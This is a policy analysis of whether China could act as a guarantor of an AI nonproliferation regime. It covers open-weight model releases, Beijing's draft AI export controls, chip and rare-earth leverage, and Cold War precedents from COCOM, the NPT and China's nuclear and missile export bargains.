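American developers keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. This protects against criminals and terrorists only until someone publishes a similarly capable model, which a Chinese company has lately done within about half a year. Mallaby told The Wire China that "we're in trouble" if someone releases an open-weight version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

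How much it helps to withhold a model depends on who could get something similar anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assigns each group a rate λ at which it finds a substitute, whether through theft, distillation or a rival's release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so publication adds, on average, that share of the model's usefulness to what the group would otherwise have. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would still add 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic criminals have almost no other way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly all of the model's usefulness for them.

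These rates are assumptions, and in Commey's wider simulations each of four release policies, from tight control to unrestricted publication, performs best under some settings. But the model helps show where China matters. The opportunists' λ stays near zero only if every developer near the frontier holds back. If American companies withhold a capability and Moonshot publishes it six months later, they have delayed its spread by six months. Chinese restraint would do little against a Russian intelligence agency, which has other ways to get the capability, but it could do a lot against the small groups that are the main target of a nonproliferation regime.

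Since mid-2026, Beijing has shown signs of wanting more control over what its companies release. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, partly because Mythos had alarmed the officials, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, but the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect, as the ChinaTechNews staff report *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) noted. That spring, Mallaby had met the chief executive of a Chinese AI company who was unsure how much longer its models could stay open.

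On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries then formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. In its published answers to questions about the draft, the commerce ministry made a nonproliferation argument for controlling China's own exports, saying that some of the technology could endanger China and humanity as a whole if non-state actors obtained it.

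*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also sets numerical thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, more than two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. Its source is a social media account linked to CCTV. The computation threshold matches the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, so Beijing was moving towards requiring licences to export model weights just as Washington dropped that requirement.

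However, the ministries' proposal is most lenient on openly published models, which a regime against non-state groups would need to control most strictly. According to Xinhua, a company that publishes a restricted model would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as it applied. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model that broke into recent versions of Firefox, became available for download at about the time of the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies must already register before exporting a listed technology, and must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use. These requirements suit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient. Stan reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to publish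 their models and license them abroad.

Beijing has therefore built the means to stop a release but has not yet used it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) also interprets the proposal as a demonstration that China can shut off the outflow. Chinese companies would probably obey. In April 2026, the authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, even though Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). Beijing could presumably also stop DeepSeek from releasing a model.

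China might also want to withhold dangerous models. Mallaby expects Chinese companies to restrict a model like Mythos at home because it would threaten China's own networks. He also worries that Beijing might tolerate open-weight versions for export, since they would disrupt Western networks. But it would be hard to publish a model only for foreigners, because Chinese hackers could download it from abroad. The threat to China's own networks is therefore a reason not to publish such a model anywhere.

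The shortage of chips probably makes Chinese developers more willing to publish their models. A company that sells access to a model has to run it for every customer, and Moonshot has already had to turn away new subscribers. If the company publishes the weights instead, whoever downloads them pays for the computing, and the company still gains users and a reputation. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Meta published its Llama models while it owned some of the world's largest computing clusters. But more chips would make it easier for Chinese companies to keep their best models on their own servers.

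Chinese and American rules give developers different incentives. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Beijing's draft would let companies sell access over the internet without a licence and would simplify licensing for those building their own data centres abroad. Both arrangements leave the weights with the developer. But Washington's remote-access rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to find computing power abroad, which gives those that want foreign users another reason to give their models away. The rule also makes their next models harder to train, which may matter more.

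### AI chips

As long as China has few chips to sell, Washington and its partners can decide who gets a large cluster, and China matters mainly as a destination for smuggled chips. If China became a serious exporter, a country that failed an inspection under Belfield's chip agreement could buy from Huawei instead, and the regime would need Beijing to refuse the sale.

The controls may be helping to create such an exporter. Sun describes a loop that starts when Washington makes foreign chips scarce. Chinese companies then rely more on domestic computing, which local governments subsidise more generously if the chips are Chinese. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it uses foreign ones. The companies adapt their software to Chinese hardware, which makes it harder to switch back. They also look for new capabilities wherever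 they can, including through distillation, and Washington responds by tightening the controls again. Chan told the House committee that the controls had also prompted a national effort to build a nearly complete chipmaking supply chain that Washington could not disrupt.

The subsidies in Sun's account are small. The Beijing zone budgets 100 million yuan a year for them, about $14 million, which is a tiny fraction of what Alibaba alone plans to spend on AI. The captive market probably matters more, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips will buy Huawei's even if they are years behind. The Chinese government also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so much of the effort would have happened without the controls. And while the controls on chips encourage Chinese chip factories, the controls on chipmaking tools hold them back. Sun accepts that the loop would break if Chinese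 chips became too weak to train competitive models.

China is a long way from being a major exporter of AI chips. Huawei does not appear to publish its overseas AI chip sales or name the buyers, but it produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia and cannot meet demand at home. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Because China depends on others for so much of its computing power, it has few chips to spare. Beijing has already increased demand for Huawei's chips by turning away Nvidia's H200s, and Chinese companies will want even more of them if Washington enforces the remote-access rule.

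China could still undermine a chip regime with small exports, well before it could compete with Nvidia. On Somala and Bye's figures, one per cent of Huawei's output in 2026 would be 15,000 chips, equivalent to at most about 2,100 Nvidia B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 on about as many older, slower chips, though the comparison overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, which lose more speed when many of them work together. Even so, Beijing could give a friendly state a useful cluster without leaving Chinese companies noticeably shorter of chips. The obvious customers would be Russia and Iran, which cannot lawfully buy advanced American chips.

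The October draft would not prevent such a sale. It lists some technology for designing AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), but the commerce ministry says it excludes products made with listed technology. Under this catalogue, Huawei might need permission to license a design to a foreign factory but not to ship the finished chips. Beijing could instead use its power to bar exports of certain dual-use goods to named countries, which the ministry can do with the approval of China's cabinet, according to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024). Since 2013, the ministry has issued several lists of goods that companies may not send to North Korea.

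The supplier paradox is therefore real, but mostly a problem for the 2030s. If Huawei stays about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, as Somala and Bye expect, Washington and its allies can police most of the chip trade without China for the rest of this decade. During that time, they need Beijing only to refrain from supplying a few thousand chips to a particular friendly country.

### Critical minerals

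China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as magnets and electronics, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which goes into some chips. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

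Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* recounts that Beijing introduced much wider controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. The new controls covered five more rare earths and some processing equipment. Beijing also claimed authority over certain goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Geopolitechs reported that people were calling this China's version of the foreign direct product rule, and that ASML was preparing for disruption.

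China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times. After Trump and Xi agreed their truce, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to lapse, Beijing extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The licence requirements for the first seven metals remain in force.

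In December 2024, Beijing imposed a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for that month's chip rules. It suspended the ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, eight days after Washington announced the remote-access rule, the commerce ministry extended the suspension until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American military users still cannot buy these goods. Beijing could have retaliated for the remote-access rule by letting the suspension expire, but chose not to. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing still had "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

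China's threat to withhold minerals works on Washington because American companies need them to make cars, missiles and chips, and cannot quickly find other suppliers. The threat would have little effect on a would-be proliferator. A criminal group doesn't need gallium to download GLM-5.3, and a government that wants a cluster buys finished chips, from Nvidia or a smuggler, rather than the minerals used to make them. A mineral embargo could punish an industrial country such as South Korea or Germany for breaking a regime's rules, but most of the states and groups that worry nonproliferation experts have few high-technology factories to shut down.

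One provision of the October 2025 rules might have reached further. According to Mayer Brown (2025), Beijing would refuse in principle to license exports for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military use, and would review uses in advanced chips and AI case by case. Together with Beijing's claim over foreign-made goods, this might have let it ask a chip factory in Taiwan where its products were going. But Washington and its allies already control those chips directly, so Chinese reviews would have added little to nonproliferation while giving Beijing something close to a veto over allied factories.

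### How the controls change China's usefulness

China is useful as a guarantor to the extent that others could get dangerous AI from it. The controls have kept China's chip industry small, which makes China less necessary to a regime that governs hardware. They have done much less to make it unnecessary to a regime that governs models, and the chip shortage may have led Chinese companies to publish more of their best work.

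Much tighter controls could change that for a while. If the Chinese lag grew to 18 or 24 months, as McGuire thinks possible, American companies would have that long to fix the weaknesses a new model exposed before a similar one became free to download. That would help a lot with software, which companies can often fix in weeks or months, but less with biological weapons, because new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. A model that could help someone make a pathogen also stays dangerous after better models come out. Even with much tighter controls, a nonproliferation regime would eventually need China.

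Looser US export controls would give China more models and chips to withhold from other countries, but would also increase the danger if China supplied those countries anyway. A stronger China would therefore be a better guarantor of nonproliferation only if it kept the rules.

The most useful thing China could do now is have its ministries remove the automatic licence for publishing models above their own thresholds and test those models first. This would require no new technology or additional chips, and China wouldn't have to end open release. In Commey's model, a delay helps if selected defenders can protect themselves before publication and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a six-month delay would give defenders about a 74% chance of protecting themselves before either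 happens.

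## How did Washington and Moscow cooperate on nuclear nonproliferation under an embargo?

The Soviet Union was under a Western technology embargo for the whole time it helped the United States write and run the nuclear nonproliferation regime. The embargo started in January 1950, eighteen years before the two governments signed the NPT, and ended in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. An embargo therefore doesn't always rule out joint leadership. But Moscow had reasons to cooperate that Beijing only partly shares. The main one was that Moscow already had the technology the treaty controlled.

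### How the embargo worked

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, met in Paris to agree on what its members would not sell to communist countries. The members never signed a treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that they had even a written agreement in its study for the US Congress, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The first seven members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Denmark, Norway and West Germany joined in 1950, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, completing the 17 members listed in Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*.

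American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western European countries $6.3 billion in aid, while their entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion.

COCOM kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. The atomic energy list covered sources of fissile material, reactors and their components. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members agreed not to sell some goods on it at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, fell to 118 in 1958, and stood at around 150 through the 1970s.

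If a company wanted to sell a banned item, its government had to ask COCOM for an exception, and every other member had to agree. In 1977, members refused 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The low refusal rate probably makes the embargo look weaker than it was, since companies seldom apply for a licence they expect to be denied.

Computers were among the most common items on the embargo list. They made up 23% of the value of approved exceptions in 1971 and 63% in 1977, partly because American companies were often the preferred or only suppliers. Soviet buyers could get some Western computers, but each sale needed its own exception and could be blocked for political reasons. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following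 April, but the contract went to a French firm.

### Drafting the NPT

While COCOM met in Paris, American and Soviet diplomats jointly chaired the main disarmament talks in Geneva, held in an eighteen-nation committee that first met in 1962. For several years they could not agree on a nonproliferation treaty, largely because Moscow feared that a NATO nuclear fleet proposed by Washington, with crews from several countries, would give West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons. Washington eventually dropped the proposal. On 24 August 1967 the two co-chairmen presented identical drafts of the treaty, with the article on inspections left blank.

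Personal trust between negotiators also helped. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, who study nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute, give an example in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks, 2018). The American negotiator George Bunn and his Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev, spent time together outside work and agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike by Lake Geneva.

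Both governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968 and announced the same day that they would negotiate limits on their own strategic weapons. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) traces the agreement to negotiate to January 1964, when the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested to a Soviet diplomat over lunch that both countries give up building large missile defences.

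Moscow does not seem to have received any relief from the embargo in return. COCOM's list had 161 items in August 1965 and 156 in September 1969. Moscow had asked for a promise about Germany, which Washington could make without selling the Soviets anything.

Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the NPT was signed. President Johnson put off the arms talks, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until March 1969. It still came into force a year later.

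### Agreeing on what not to sell

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium it had made with imported technology. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, wanted suppliers to tighten their rules but worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pressed for this by itself. His staff suggested securing Soviet support first, as Potter and Bidgood recount. One of his deputies noted that Soviet nuclear export policy was at least as strict as American policy in every area. Kissinger raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who brought him a reply just before a meeting with President Ford, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

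Six COCOM members and the Soviet Union began meeting in London in 1975. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen governments: nine COCOM members, four countries under COCOM's embargo, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The Western governments were working with Moscow to decide what to withhold from other countries while they continued to set the embargo against Moscow through COCOM in Paris.

Joseph Nye led the American delegation twice in 1977. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), he recalled that the two countries had cooperated "quite well". The Soviets would have held out longer for a stricter rule, under which suppliers would sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The Americans knew that France would never accept this, and Moscow went along with a compromise. The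 fifteen suppliers agreed on common guidelines that September and published them through the IAEA in 1978. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which China joined in 2004.

The two governments also shared intelligence. In the summer of 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa was building a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow did this while the two were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war, and it risked exposing a spy who had probably told it where to look. American satellites found the site, and Washington and its allies pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa halted the test preparations but went on to build six bombs.

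### After the invasion of Afghanistan

These successes came mostly during détente, when the embargo was softening. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, so Moscow may have cooperated because its access to Western goods was improving. The years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 are a better test. Washington then persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987).

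| | The embargo | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | COCOM ends exceptions for the Soviet Union | |
| 1981 | In July, President Reagan wins allied support for a high-level COCOM meeting | In February, the two governments hold consultations in Vienna |
| 1982 | In January, COCOM holds its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years | In October, Washington proposes up to three days of talks |
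| 1985 | In February, COCOM approves the results of a full review of its list | American and Soviet diplomats work together at the NPT's review conference |

In these years COCOM added chipmaking equipment, robotics, telephone switching equipment and software to its list, among other things. Members also settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones and keeping them on the rest.

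Nye (1982), in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, wrote that cooperation seemed to have diminished and warned that a common interest might not survive the tension. Declassified cables in *Nuclear*, a Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder on the Soviet Union, show that officials on both sides were trying to keep cooperating. At the February 1981 consultations, the Soviets made detailed proposals for bringing more countries into the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. They later complained that Washington was slow to reply.

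In December 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, told his ambassador in Moscow to pursue nonproliferation with Gromyko. Haig described the Soviets as strong supporters of restraint in nuclear supply. They had suggested reconvening the London group, but Washington opposed the idea because it expected poorer countries to complain of discrimination. The following June the State Department's *Response to USA Institute on Proposed Arms Control Topics* (1982) authorised the embassy to mention four possible areas of nonproliferation work informally to a Soviet researcher.

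Relations remained bad when George Shultz, who had succeeded Haig, met Gromyko for three hours on 28 September 1982. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* reports that Gromyko called relations "politically tense" and asked whether the United States wanted coexistence or confrontation. A month later, Shultz proposed talks in Washington for 14 to 16 December. His draft agenda included a working group on export controls, with a session on goods that have both nuclear and other uses. COCOM's ministers had met nine months earlier to tighten the embargo, whose main target was the Soviet Union, and Washington was now proposing to discuss with Moscow how to control dual-use exports to other countries.

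The cables record Washington's proposals but little about their results, though the cooperation clearly lasted. Bidgood and Potter (2021), in *End of an Era*, describe an ambitious programme of joint work in the mid-1970s and the 1980s, amid "basic distrust, political animosity, and military competition". The Russian editors Orlov and Semenov (2021), in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, also find that the two countries kept cooperating on nonproliferation despite their differences.

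Other forms of arms control did worse. American and Soviet officials met four times in 1977 and 1978 to discuss nuclear deployments in the Indian Ocean, but worsening relations ended the talks permanently, according to *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia* (Topychkanov, 2025). An agreement would have limited the superpowers' own forces, whereas most of their nonproliferation work limited other countries.

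Each government was also easier on its friends. Haig complained that Moscow was Libya's main nuclear supplier and would not press India to restrain its weapons work. Washington resumed aid to Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Nye regretted that it had not tied the aid more clearly to Pakistan's nuclear programme. A nonproliferation regime can apparently survive a good deal of such favouritism.

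The cooperation broke down long after COCOM had closed. Russia stopped discussing with the United States how to deter withdrawals from the NPT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, according to PIR Center's *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* (2025). In 2018 Potter and Bidgood watched the two delegations trade insults at an NPT meeting in Geneva. Washington had imposed new sanctions by then, so the breakdown also coincided with economic pressure. Still, the COCOM embargo at its strictest did less damage to the partnership than the later collapse in relations.

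### Why the embargo and the cooperation did not collide

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four months before COCOM began work. The Soviets had their own uranium, reactors and enrichment plants. COCOM's atomic energy list overlapped with the goods that the NPT and the suppliers' guidelines later covered, but this hardly mattered because Moscow did not need to buy those goods. The embargo hurt Moscow in computers and machine tools, which the NPT did not govern, so Moscow could help enforce nuclear export rules without giving up anything it was trying to import.

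Moscow also had good reason to want those rules. In 1982 Nye listed India, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq as possible new nuclear states, all of them nearer to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Washington feared new nuclear states as well, although some Americans concluded that proliferation would hurt Moscow more and that Washington need not help prevent it. Washington told South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, that they could not expect to keep that protection while developing nuclear weapons.

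The NPT placed few obligations on Washington and Moscow, and did not cap their arsenals or require them to accept IAEA inspections. Both offered to open some civilian plants to inspectors, but the Soviet offer was still only a plan in October 1982, when Shultz put it on his agenda. The treaty also recognised the Soviet Union as a nuclear power with the same rights as the United States, while COCOM was treating it as an enemy.

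Nye later gave a theoretical account of this arrangement in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (online 2009), arguing that two rivals can follow shared rules on particular subjects, such as proliferation, without any rules for the rivalry as a whole. This works only if the subjects are separable. The nuclear regime and the computer embargo were separable because they concerned different goods.

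### How much of this carries over to AI

An embargo and nonproliferation cooperation are harder to separate with chips, because Washington denies China the same goods that most proposed AI regimes would count and track. The Soviet Union never had to police a trade on which its own nuclear programme depended, but if Chinese officials helped inspectors find diverted chips in Malaysia, they would often be cutting off Chinese buyers.

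China is also behind in AI and trying to catch up, but that need not rule out cooperation. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States in 1968, and the NPT suited it partly because it could keep building them. An AI regime that restricted only third parties would likewise leave China free to catch up. But the COCOM embargo could not take away the Soviet Union's standing as a nuclear power, whereas the chip controls are meant to hold China back in the field where it would be a guarantor. If the controls work as well as their supporters hope, China will have less standing to defend and more reason to see the regime as part of the effort to hold it back.

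The parallel is much closer for AI models. China already has capable ones, and export controls cannot take them away. Beijing also has its own reasons to fear misuse, including the threat to Chinese networks. In his interview with The Wire China, Mallaby says that China "quite like[s] regulating the internet" and that Nikita Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba, was not a trustworthy partner either. Mallaby would open talks on nonproliferation while keeping the chip controls for now. Even McGuire accepts that parts of such a deal could work amid fierce competition.

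A regime limited to model weights would therefore resemble the Cold War one in structure, since each country would hold back what it already makes and neither would need the other's supplies. But China would give up more than Moscow did through nuclear restraint, because Chinese companies have built much of their following abroad on free downloads. The Soviet nuclear industry belonged to the state and did not win customers by giving its designs away.

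Verification would also be harder for AI. A nuclear power that secretly helps another country has to ship materials or equipment, or send experts over a long period, and intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing. A developer can publish a model in an afternoon, and although everyone would then know, it would be too late to do anything about it. To prevent a release, each government would need some confidence beforehand in how the other tests and guards its models, whereas the NPT never required the superpowers to open their weapons laboratories to each other.

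The AI talks also lack the kind of specialists who made the nuclear partnership work. Bunn and Timerbaev were among specialists who dealt with one another for decades, and the Americans had an agency whose main job was arms control. Bessent and He Lifeng could appoint specialists fairly quickly, but trust like that between Bunn and Timerbaev would take longer to build.

Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School doubts the nuclear analogy for a different reason. In a debate with Mallaby, he argued that governments know what a nuclear weapon is but would struggle to separate harmful from harmless uses of AI in a treaty. COCOM's experience supports his argument. Its members agreed easily about weapons and reactors but argued for ten years over which computers were too powerful to sell. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a similar limit for AI models and change it every few months as the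 models improved.

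## How did China go from proliferator to member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

The Soviet Union already opposed the spread of nuclear weapons when it began drafting the NPT with the United States. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, China had no objection to other states getting the bomb, and in the 1980s it helped Pakistan build one. But in 2004 it joined the NSG, which exists to stop such help. In between, Washington twice offered China American technology in return for restraint, first in nuclear power and then in satellite launches. These two trades are the closest precedents for exchanging chips for safety commitments.

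### Exports for hard currency

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and stayed outside the NPT until 1992. Its nuclear exports began mainly as a way to make money. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate quoted in the US Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), China's cabinet realised in late 1979 that it could not pay for its modernisation plans and told its ministries to start selling surpluses. From 1981 China exported nuclear materials without IAEA inspections, "mainly to earn hard currency". The reported customers included Argentina and South Africa.

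China gave Pakistan much more than surplus materials. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who once ran Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China gave his country 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. He said China also supplied 15 tons of uranium gas for making more, and the blueprint of a bomb it had already tested (Shirley Kan, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, 2015). In exchange, China got the centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe. Khan had reasons to exaggerate, but American intelligence reportedly concluded in 2004 that he had sold Libya a bomb design that came from China, which supports at least part of his story.

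### The nuclear power agreement

China also wanted to buy foreign reactors. It planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, a market worth perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion. American companies could not sell reactors there without a cooperation agreement between the two governments, and in January 1983 US negotiators linked the sales to China's nuclear exports. China applied to join the IAEA that September and became a member on 1 January 1984. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in the United States that "we do not engage in nuclear proliferation ourselves". In April officials initialed the agreement in Beijing as President Reagan watched.

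Kan and Holt (2007), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, report that China would not give its assurances in writing. Representative Edward Markey told a House committee that the American negotiator had reportedly written down his understanding of China's new policy, and that Chinese officials had declined to sign it but nodded. According to Reagan's arms control director, China also "adamantly refused" to accept IAEA inspections of what it bought. The agreement the two governments signed in July 1985 provided only for exchanges of information and visits, on terms they would settle later.

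Markey called this "a policy of selective proliferation". Another congressman, Stephen Solarz, answered that China could help other countries build weapons with or without an agreement, and that an agreement might draw it into the nonproliferation system. Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified that the visits would be effective, that China had given more information about its nonproliferation policies, and that the United States remained free to refuse requests to reprocess fuel. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress also required the president to certify that China had given clear assurances that it was not helping any non-nuclear state get the bomb and would not do so in future.

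Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush issued the certifications. President Clinton later explained that Washington had held back because Chinese organisations were still in contact with Pakistan's weapons programme. China did put some civilian plants under IAEA inspection in 1989 and join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state in March 1992. But in 1991 it had also supplied Iran with 1.8 tons of natural uranium, a transfer the IAEA discovered only in 2003.

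In 1996, news reports revealed that a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company had sold Khan's laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The laboratory was not under inspection, so the sale apparently violated the NPT. Washington reportedly had the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreigners buy American goods, suspend financing for deals in China for a month. Chinese leaders insisted they had not known about the sale. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, citing a new Chinese promise, and the next day Beijing publicly pledged that all its nuclear transfers would be under IAEA inspection.

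The rest came quickly because both governments wanted results for President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in October 1997. American companies were lobbying for access to a market they now valued at up to $50 billion. In September China issued its first regulations on nuclear exports. On 16 October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers that lists goods countries should sell only under IAEA inspection. It also promised, in a confidential letter to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and the White House's *China Nuclear Certification* (1998) announced that China had met the conditions in US law. Congress let its review period expire in March.

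China seems to have kept the main part of its promise on Iran. It cancelled a uranium conversion plant and suspended the sale of two power reactors. The record of smaller exporters is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a 2015 update of Kan and Holt's report, reviewed public intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011 and found no nuclear cooperation with Iran by the Chinese government or companies. Kan, writing for the same service that year, cites an intelligence report of "some interactions of concern" in early 2003 and later sales of sensitive metals and valves by Chinese firms. The two accounts may define "cooperation" differently. Either way, Beijing did not stop every company from selling sensitive goods.

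China's reward came slowly. For five years American officials held up some technology licences because they wanted a general assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered assurances case by case. The first large sale came in 2007, 22 years after the two governments had signed the agreement. The American company Westinghouse agreed to supply four reactors, at an announced value of $8 billion, along with the technology for China to build its own.

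### Missiles and satellites

The second trade concerned the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile that China was selling to Pakistan. Several Western governments had set up the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear weapon requires. China was not a member, so Washington asked it to follow the MTCR guidelines without joining.

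Washington used satellite launches as an inducement. Since 1988 it had allowed companies to send American-made satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets, which earned China foreign currency. After Tiananmen, each export needed a presidential waiver as well as a licence. The main launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, was also one of the first that Washington punished for missile exports, so the same firm stood to gain from restraint and lose from sanctions. Kan's account allows a comparison of the four rounds of bargaining.

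| Round | What Washington did | What China promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions on two companies in June 1991 and lifted them in March 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines | China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions on the aerospace ministry and its companies in August 1993 and lifted them in November 1994 | The same again, in a joint statement | The CIA named China the leading foreign supplier of goods related to weapons of mass destruction in late 1996 |
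| 2000 | Concluded that China had sold complete M-11s, but waived sanctions and agreed to process satellite licences again | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001 |
| 2001–03 | Imposed new sanctions in September 2001 and again in 2003 | Nothing new, but China published the promised rules in August 2002 | Washington kept the sanctions, and satellite exports stayed blocked |

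China kept its first promise for about a year at most. Some observers connected the November 1992 delivery with President Bush's decision two months earlier to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, but Kan thinks China had probably already planned the delivery. The Clinton administration did not officially conclude that the missiles were in Pakistan until 2000. The evidence may have been hard to confirm, but officials also had a reason not to look too closely, because by law a finding would have triggered sanctions they did not want.

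The United States did not keep up its side for long either. In November 2000 it offered only to process satellite licences, without promising to approve them, and even that offer lasted less than ten months. The sanctions of September 2001 named one company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, over sales to Pakistan. But under the Helms Amendment, a US law, missile sanctions on one Chinese company also applied to all Chinese government work on missiles, space systems, electronics and military aircraft, which shut the whole country out of the satellite trade. By October 2003 China had gone three years without a commercial launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003). When Beijing finally published a list of controlled missile goods modelled on the MTCR's, the State Department welcomed it politely but did not reopen the satellite trade.

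China eventually gave up the trade that had started the dispute. In 2012 Vann Van Diepen, the State Department official responsible for missile proliferation, said China was no longer selling complete MTCR-restricted missiles, or whole factories for making them, as it had in the 1980s and 1990s. But Chinese companies have continued to sell parts and materials. The State Department reported in April 2026 that organisations in China were the main source of a range of equipment for Iran's ballistic missile programme.

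### Joining the suppliers

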